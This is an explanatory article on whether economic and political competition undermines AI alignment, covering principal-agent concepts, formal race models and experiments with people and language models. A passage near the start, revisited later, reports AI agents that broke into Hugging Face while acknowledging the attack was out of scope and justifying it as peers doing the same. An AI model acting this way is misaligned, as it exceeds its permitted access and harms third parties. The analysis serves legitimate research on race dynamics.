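# Does economic and political competition among humans undermine AI goal alignment?

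## What goal alignment means when people compete

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we should be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. Engineers now work on the problem mostly through training. People rate a model's answers or write principles for it, and training pushes the model towards behaviour that scores well. A system's goal alignment is the degree to which it pursues the goals that some person or group wants it to pursue.

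The firms and governments that build AI compete with one another, and many of their customers compete for jobs, sales or votes. Researchers disagree about how this affects alignment. Some expect competition to ruin the prospects for alignment because developers in a hurry skip precautions. Others expect it to help because customers can abandon a product that ignores their wishes. Still others fear a single winner more than a race.

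Economists use the word "principal" for the person, firm or state whose goals a system should serve. Employers are principals to their employees, and shareholders to the managers of their company. Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply the term to AI in *Aligned with Whom?* and list three ways delegating to a machine can fail. The principal may misjudge what she wants. She may fail to convey it, like the man in one of their examples who tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother Jonathan, and wakes up his boss. Or the system may turn the right goal into the wrong actions. For example, a developer who wants a résumé screener free of racial bias leaves race out of the training data, but the program uses names, addresses and schools as substitutes and still discriminates.

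More capable systems can fail on a larger scale. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the hack and described it as a misalignment incident. According to Großmann, the agents acknowledged in their messages that the attack was outside the intended scope, but carried on. One agent justified this by writing that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

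### Aligned with whom?

In all these cases, the operator got something they did not want. Korinek and Balwit treat the phone call and the résumé screener as failures of direct alignment, meaning that the system did not accomplish its operator's goals. The Hugging Face hack happened four years after their paper, but it fits the same category. A socially aligned system must also serve the wider group of people it affects.

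The paper's everyday example is a social network. Mark develops a recommendation model that keeps users engaged, as he intended, but also sharply increases political polarisation. He finds out and changes nothing. The model is directly aligned, because it achieves the goal he gave it, but socially misaligned. In another version of the example, elsewhere in the paper, the polarisation dismays Mark. The failure is then one of direct alignment, because he set a goal narrower than what he wanted. The model is identical in both versions, so an engineer who inspected only the model could not tell which kind of failure it was.

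Polarisation is an externality here, a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Externalities can be good. A tool for scientific discovery, for example, may benefit society far more than it benefits its developer. Korinek and Balwit do not ask operators to eliminate the harmful ones, since a system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having. Social alignment requires a balance of gains and harms that society would choose. Some practitioners also distinguish alignment to society from alignment to a user. A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, remarked that a model "may be aligned to its user but not to society".

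What society would choose is often unclear. Condorcet observed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few mild conditions, the only way to combine individual rankings that always avoids this sort of problem is to let one person dictate. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking. People who cannot agree whether B is better than C may still agree that A is better than both, and a system counts as socially aligned if it never goes against the rankings people generally agree on. This standard is workable but gives little guidance, and it gives less as the group grows, because larger groups agree on less.

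Großmann objects to counting every harmful system as misaligned, because people could then apply the label to any failure afterwards but couldn't use it to predict one. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and Transformers later severely damaged society. The system would count as misaligned in hindsight, although it had acted as its makers wished. Großmann's remedy resembles the rule in negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could know at the time. If every harm that rivals do with AI counted as misalignment, competition would undermine alignment by definition, and no evidence could help settle the question.

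A finer diagnosis comes from LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, who places misalignment along three axes:

- **Objectives:** how well the formal target of the system captures what the principal really wants.
- **Information:** how far people can observe, understand and check what the system does.
- **Principals:** whose goals count, among developers, users and the people whom the system affects.

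Predictive policing models have a faulty objective. Police forces want less crime, but nobody can train a model on future crime, so developers use past arrests, which measure where police have been at least as much as where crime occurs. The model forecasts more crime in heavily policed districts, so police send more officers there, and the arrests they make confirm the forecast. Residents bear most of the model's effects, but they cannot inspect it and have the least power to correct it.

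Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another. A system with a perfect objective can still fail because nobody can verify its outputs, and a transparent, high-performing one can serve its owners at everyone else's expense. LaCroix concludes that alignment is always relative to somebody, and that the useful question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it adds information as a factor to the distinction between direct and social alignment. LaCroix attributes much of the opacity of AI systems to organisational incentives and institutional secrecy, and a firm with rivals has a reason to keep secrets.

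### Disagreement and competition

*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022), criticizes alignment researchers for tending to imagine either a single user or the whole of humanity, when most real cases lie in between. A household robot might serve two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's. A tactical adviser might serve an army platoon whose lieutenant, sergeants and soldiers have different ambitions and risk tolerances, with a few hundred enemy fighters and a few thousand civilians nearby. Miller argued that if humans are not aligned with each other, it will be very hard to align any AI system with "humans in general".

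One reader replied that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, and that an aligned AI need only make those improvements, such as saving a person who is dying of cancer. Miller was unconvinced, arguing that people cannot even agree to spend serious public money on longevity research. The reader seems to be right about the extreme cases, and Korinek and Balwit's partial ranking is a more careful version of the same reply. The reply works less well for another difficulty, which Miller's examples mix in with disagreement.

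People disagree when they want different things, and they compete when one party's gain depends on beating another. A teenager and a grandparent may want the music at different volumes, and a good robot could find a compromise or move the speaker. But no adviser can bring victory to both a platoon and the enemy fighters. People can compete even when they have the same values, as when two patients want a doctor's last appointment. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) considers this situation for AI agents that act on behalf of users, and raises the possibility that agents for well-resourced people will repeatedly take the scarce slots. It suggests caps on allocations and priority queues, which change the rules of the contest but not what people want.

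Such contests take place among individuals, among firms and among states.

Good evidence about individuals comes from Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a cover letter tailored to a job post with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs, or roughly 51 bids per job. Access to the tool made workers' letters match the posts more closely. It may also have raised a worker's chance of hearing back by 5.2%, though that estimate is not robust. But the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, including for letters written without the tool. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the site's tool may not account for the whole fall. The tool gave each worker the polished letter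 he asked for, but polished letters became a weaker signal to employers. Employers gave more weight to past reputation instead, so newcomers without one are the most likely to lose out. The paper does not discuss alignment, and it found no change in total hiring or in wages.

When a firm does well, its rivals normally lose business. Korinek and Balwit imagine two corporations whose AI systems compete for market share. Each system serves its own company and imposes a large negative externality on the other, yet society permits this as long as the firms obey the law and consumers benefit. Both systems can therefore be socially aligned at the level of the nation. Since a competitor's lost sales are not a sign of misalignment, an assessment should look for harm to people outside the competition. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, matter most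 here because they compete in building AI as well as in using it.

States compete without a common government to set the rules. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some people expect the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans) to dominate the world, and that this prospect could set off intense competition between the United States and China. They fear "a race to the bottom on safety practices", though they note that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Competition between states and competition between firms also reinforce each other. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who appeals to national rivalry to argue for his company when he stresses the importance of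 actions that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

### How two developers can both end up rushing

Competition can make people less careful even when all of them would prefer more care. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful about alignment or to rush, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that developer.

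| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing in either case, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. They finish with 2 each when they could have had 4 each. Mutual rushing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A developer who turned careful alone would drop from 2 to 0. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either developer could go from 4 to 5 by rushing.

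The dilemma also involves an externality. When developer A abandons care while B remains careful, A gains 1 and B loses 4, but A considers only its own gain. A promise to be careful does not help by itself, because each developer would gain by breaking it. The developers would also need a penalty for cheating and verification, which is any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

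Whether the game is a dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs. If customers punish careless products, the payoff for rushing alone might be 3 rather than 5. Care is then the best response to care, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if confident enough that the other will. The table also leaves out everyone who is not a developer. If a rushed system injures the public, the outcome in the bottom right-hand corner is worse than the two developers' scores indicate.

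The statement that competition undermines alignment combines two claims, and evidence for one need not support the other. The first is that competition makes developers less careful about alignment, so their systems depart from the goals they intended. The second is that competition changes which goals people choose to give their systems. For example, a company could test a recommendation model for a year and end up with one that maximises screen time flawlessly. Another company could choose a goal that nearly everyone would endorse, but release the system before checking that it pursues that goal. The prisoner's dilemma above concerns only the first claim, because neither developer in it chooses the system's goal.

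## Why a race can reduce the care taken over alignment: the formal models

The prisoner's dilemma gives each developer only two choices, but a real developer can take any amount of care in between. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a sliding scale of care to model a race, a contest in which finishing first brings a large reward and precautions slow developers down. It calculates how likely the race is to end in disaster. Several later models build on this one.

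### A race with a sliding scale of care

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

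A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins with a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Taking full precautions lowers a team's score by one point. If capabilities range up to 10, the most skilled team will usually win regardless of the precautions any team takes. If they range only up to 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on which team takes the fewest precautions.

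Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams are in the same position, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

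- **The gain:** The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it on average, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference between winning and losing is se. The gain is therefore εse/µ.
- **The loss:** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

At a Nash equilibrium the team cannot benefit by raising or lowering s, so the gain equals the loss and se/µ = 1/n. This gives s = µ/(en). Safety cannot exceed 1, so the formula applies when µ is below en, and teams take full precautions when µ is en or more. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

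Extra teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. Enmity between teams also reduces safety, because it makes losing to a rival worse.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time, and half of those wins are safe, so its average payoff is 1/4. Like the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma, both teams would do better if both took full precautions, which would give each an average of 1/2. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80%. With two teams and enmity of only 0.5, en equals 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

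### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams take the fewest precautions because they are unlikely to win, and so unlikely to cause a disaster. The most capable team still wins. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, s = x/2, so even the strongest possible team takes only as much care as a team that doesn't know its own capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 66.7%.

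If all capabilities are public, the gap between the top two teams, Δ, determines how careful the leader can be. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. Two capabilities picked at random between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so at e = 1 safety averages 1/3 and the risk is again 66.7%.

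The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team has to consider that it might be ahead, in which case cutting safety could throw away a safe victory. Weak teams gamble by cutting safety once they learn that they are weak, and a small cut could decide the race between rivals who know they are close.

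More teams usually raise the risk, and they lower it only where the race was already fairly safe. Suppose teams know only their own capabilities, enmity is 0.5, and skill matters a lot (µ = 5). With two teams, only those with a capability below 1.5 cut corners, and the chance that both fall below that cut-off is 9%. With five teams the cut-off rises to 3, but the chance that all five fall below it is only 7.8%. The best of five weak teams also tends to be closer to the cut-off than the best of two, and so more careful. The overall risk falls from 3.0% to 1.3%.

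These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real developers. The model is more useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, although later models give different directions for some factors.

### Luck, and the danger of falling behind

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. Its decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a lead counts. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52.5% of the time at m = 1 and 99.3% at m = 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

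The finding about information also depends on how much luck matters. When capabilities range up to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above roughly 6. Below that, secrecy can be more dangerous, because states that know they are closely matched gain little by cutting corners, and states that know they are far apart have little reason to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the missile race of the 1950s, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. The example fits the model only loosely, since the Americans had false information rather than none.

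They also suggest that competition influences developers more as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and American spending rose steeply. In 1945 the United States went ahead with the first nuclear test, although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be unlikely. The war alone would explain much of this. But if the pattern holds for AI, developers' care while the technology was far off is a poor guide to how they will behave when it is close.

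In both of these models, teams choose their level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead lets two states wait and learn. Each state has a knowledge level from one to three and some chance of moving up each period. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At level three, it can deploy without any risk of disaster.

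Being able to wait changes which races are dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case, the risk is highest when the rivals are level. The same is true in *Safety Not Guaranteed* if the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, because the laggard then holds back until it has caught up. But a capable laggard facing a very hostile rival takes a chance on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could build something equally powerful more safely, so the risk would fall. Human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were also more likely to choose unsafe development when they lagged.

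Making a technology safer can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, both states can hold back. If safety research cuts that chance to just under 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they can, and the overall risk rises. Further safety improvements then reduce it. A partial advance in alignment could likewise increase the risk if it made developers confident enough to release systems they would otherwise have withheld. Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model.

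### Racing at a loss

Economists usually expect uncertainty to make people wait before they do something irreversible. Suppose a firm can build a factory for 100, and in a year it will learn whether the factory is worth 200 or 40, with equal odds. If the firm builds today, it gains 20 on average. If it waits a year and builds only in the good case, it gains 50 on average. The worse the possible mistake, the more a firm gains by waiting, so a technology that could cause a global catastrophe ought to make its developers very patient.

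Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this reasoning fails in a race where a catastrophe would hit everyone. Two developers, which Tan imagines as states, are each deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is aligned and creates value V, of which the follower receives a share S. With probability 1 − π it is misaligned, and the catastrophe costs each of them D. Their average payoffs are:

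- **Leader:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But leading is profitable only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where a developer expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if its rival deploys first.

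For example, let I = 10, D = 1,000, π = 0.8, V = 100 and S = 0, so the follower gains nothing. The leader's average payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower's is −200. Each developer would rather lead, although leading makes it worse off than if nobody had deployed. The suicide region runs from V = 12.5 to V = 262.5. Doubling D, the harm from a catastrophe, would raise the upper limit to 512.5 and leave the lower limit at 12.5.

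Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's model because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so it risks nuclear war only by attacking. In the model, the developer that holds back suffers the catastrophe anyway.

The advantage of leading grows if each developer thinks its own work is safer. Suppose a developer believes that its system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance. With D = 1,000, this 10-point difference adds 100 to the advantage of leading. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may then be the most eager to lead, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals.

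All of this assumes that at least one developer will deploy, so that the only choice is between leading and following. If neither deployed, both would get 0 in the example for the time being, and further safety research would raise π. Tan replies that a rival's acceleration is the default once a race is under way. But Tan also describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published in 2025 by the research organisation RAND, in which the developers choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. So the prospect of a large catastrophe deters developers if their restraint makes it less likely, but not if they believe somebody else will deploy regardless. Roussel (2026) argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

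Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. The first is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause that commits the winner to hand over part of its profits. In the example, giving the follower a 25% share raises the lower threshold only from 12.5 to 25, and removing the region entirely takes a share of about 49%. The second is liability, with a regulator making developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without independent safety certification. The penalty has to apply before a catastrophe because nobody could collect it afterwards. A deposit of 2D would make the leader weigh the harm to both developers, but Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Smaller deposits would still make developers somewhat more patient.

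*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay fixed, a larger share goes to speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. The model also gives a reason against always restricting developers' computing power, because when there are few firms, extra resources can go into safety as well as speed.

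### How much depends on the assumptions

Most of these models have one big prize, but so far several frontier developers have sold competing systems at the same time, and coming second has not put them out of business. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that the contest between the United States and China is a race. If they are right, losing is less harmful than it is in the models. In Armstrong and colleagues' no-information case, two teams with enmity of 0.1 take full precautions whenever µ is at least 0.2.

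But developers' beliefs about the prize matter more than the prize itself. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American programme, although Germany never built one. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume a fixed trade-off, in which every team loses the same amount of speed for each unit of safety it adds. In practice, a developer that slows down can use the time to learn how to make later systems safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, includes this kind of learning in a model of three labs. The labs are moving from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Under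 a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%.

The first pair of figures is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. The benefit of going slowly also depends on how fast safety knowledge grows, and Gan set that rate to fit the same scenario. The split between causes may be more informative than the totals. If the labs no longer competed for the prize but still ignored the danger they created for one another, over 90% of the difference in risk would disappear. That share falls to 69% if the risk at full speed is 25%. Competition for the prize also accounts for less of the difference if one first removes the labs' disregard for the danger they create for one another.

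Most of these races have no regulator, and the effect of adding one would depend on what it controlled. Gan finds that making every lab raise its spending on safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because the labs still gain by going fast. Gan criticizes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, on the same grounds. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

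One developer's restraint is less effective than a common rule. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly should cause its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, other labs also slow down, but they only partly match the first lab's restraint, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. Another remedy in Gan's model is for every lab to publish its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with the finding that information can increase risk, because knowing that a rival is close is different from having all its discoveries. In practice, publication is delayed and labs keep some research private.

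In most of these models, the first disaster ends the race, so nobody can learn from it. Real accidents can be much smaller and leave time to study what went wrong, as the Hugging Face hack did for developers and investigators. Tan doubts that such warnings would slow a race, because they mainly raise people's estimates of D, which cancels out. But an accident could also lower their estimates of π, which does not cancel out. In the numerical example, halving π raises the lower threshold from 12.5 to 25, still far below V = 100, so the developers would keep racing. An accident would have more effect if it led governments to introduce liability or made developers expect restraint from one another.

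### If alignment makes a product more useful

In all the race models above, precautions are a burden on the developer. But an AI system that does what its users want is worth more to them, so some alignment work should help a developer win.

The risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model depends heavily on how much safety sets a team back. Suppose a unit of safety lowers a team's score by k points instead of one, so that its score is c − ks. Repeating the no-information derivation gives s = µ/(ken), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 80% at k = 1, as before. It falls to 60% at k = 0.5 and to zero at k = 0.2. If precautions improve the product so much that k is negative, every team takes all of them, however much it hates its rivals. Competition then makes the teams more careful, because a careless team has a worse product and loses.

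But k probably differs from one precaution to another. Training a model to reliably follow instructions makes it easier to sell. Spending three months checking whether it would misbehave in some rare situation delays the release, and customers may never notice the difference. A developer in a race has reason to do plenty of the first kind of work and little of the second, even if the second does more to prevent a catastrophe. A product that pleases its users is therefore weak evidence that its developer took care over rare dangers. Because the reward comes from usefulness to the buyer, it also gives developers no reason to protect people who neither build the system nor pay for it.

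## How people, language models and AI developers behave in a race

The race models assume that developers weigh every payoff correctly. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless, or may copy one another. To find out how people behave, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid volunteers to race. They published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

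### People racing for money

The volunteers played online in pairs, and each took the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

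Players also earned a small number of points in each round. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. Unsafe therefore always earned a player more in a single round, but at the end the winner, and only the winner, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

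In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe tie and finish with 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, she finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even where the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe round in nine gives her only a 10% chance of a setback, so she earns about 99 points on average and her rival earns 8.6. But her rival has the same incentive, and if both choose Unsafe in every round, they tie again and average 27 points each at a maximum risk of 60%, or 7 at 90%. In the group with a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe average 61 points each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe, so they had no common interest in being careful.

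After the first round, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe in about 56% of decisions. They also expected play to reflect each person's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand by offering a choice of six gambles, but it made no detectable difference.

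The researchers then added the 10% group, whose players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Perhaps people do respond to risk when the difference is large enough, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The gap in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

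The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. Domingos and Han found this in 2,888 decisions by 338 players, but they looked for such patterns only after their predictions had failed. When the race was roughly level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that the player would next choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (a regression coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so the player who was behind was more likely to choose it.

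Neither pattern is firmly established. The effect of race position is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048; the usual limit is 0.05), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out each player's first move. It also disappears among players who had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of the rival's last move is better supported, but in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, it has an odds ratio of about 1.3 and falls just short of significance (p = 0.057). Because each move may be a response to all the earlier ones, Domingos and Han treat these results as associations and do not claim that one Unsafe move causes the next.

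They also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. At a maximum risk of 10%, players who always chose Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to open with Safe and then copy. Copying can sustain either Safe or Unsafe play, so a pair's first moves matter a lot. If two players who copy each other both start Safe, they stay Safe for the whole race. The simulation fits the human data best when success has very little influence on which strategies spread, which suggests that much of people's behavior was noise.

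The experiment is limited as evidence about alignment because it had no comparison group without competition. Every player had a rival and a prize to win, so we cannot tell how much of the 58% was due to competing. Someone developing a technology alone, with the same payments and the same risk, might also have chosen Unsafe quite often because it paid more. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to events within a race than about how racing itself affects them.

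A setback also took away only the winner's earnings. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a disaster wipes out every team's payoff, and a real alignment failure can injure people who never entered the race. Putting strangers at risk might make some players more careful, but it might make others less careful because they would no longer bear the whole loss themselves.

### Language models in the same race

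If developers delegate decisions to AI agents, how those agents behave in a race also matters. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

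The phrase "extreme policies" in the paper's full title means that most models played in a narrow or all-or-nothing way, and some were extremely cautious. The researchers sorted the human players into four rough types, and 39% of them fell into the most careful type, compared with 99% of GPT-5-nano's games. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was high. Human players covered nearly the whole range from always Safe to always Unsafe at each level of risk.

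Claude Opus 5's choices look sensible given the payoffs. Two players who always make the same choice do best by choosing Unsafe at 10% and Safe at the higher levels, and a model playing against its own copy is in roughly that position. But rival companies would probably use different models, and the experiment did not test different models against each other. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a careful model would stay careful against a reckless one.

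Instructions affected the models' choices much more than anything in the race did. In some games, the prompt described the company's executive on a six-point scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the lowest to the highest level raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among humans, measured risk preference had almost no relation to how they played. A company that tells its agents to be bold is likely to get agents that take more risks. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, such agents are directly aligned, since their carelessness comes from their principal.

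Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. The models did not become steadily less safe as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results are a poor test of the prediction from Armstrong and colleagues' model that extra teams usually reduce safety, because adding players also changed the payments and lengthened the prompt.

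It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers quizzed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and got expected payoffs right only 17% of the time. None of the seven models compared with humans took this quiz. Some of them may have reacted to the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" without calculating much.

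### Language models as advisers

A government or company might ask a language model what to do about a rival and then make the decision itself. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on such advice, using 1,535 dilemmas that GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended faster deployment.

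The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61% of all scenarios, but in only 47% of the 490 that were prisoner's dilemmas. Grok 4.1 Fast reached mutual cooperation in 2% of the prisoner's dilemmas and Claude Opus 4.5 in 98%. Both faced the same incentives, so incentives alone cannot explain why their recommendations differed, and how a developer trains its model must matter a great deal too.

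In assurance games, where a player's only reason to defect is doubt that the other player will cooperate, the models reached the best outcome just 57% of the time. Developers whose customers punish careless products could likewise rush because none of them trusts the others to be careful.

How a dilemma was presented also affected the advice. Adding numerical payoffs to the story reduced the rate of socially best outcomes by about 11 percentage points in games where the two sides' interests conflict. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the numbers, the models chose the self-interested option in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A leader who asks for a cold strategic analysis may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes what is at stake. The most effective remedy was adding a trusted mediator who recommends an action to each side, which raised the rate of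 best outcomes by 31 percentage points across six models, although the mediator was only extra text in the prompt.

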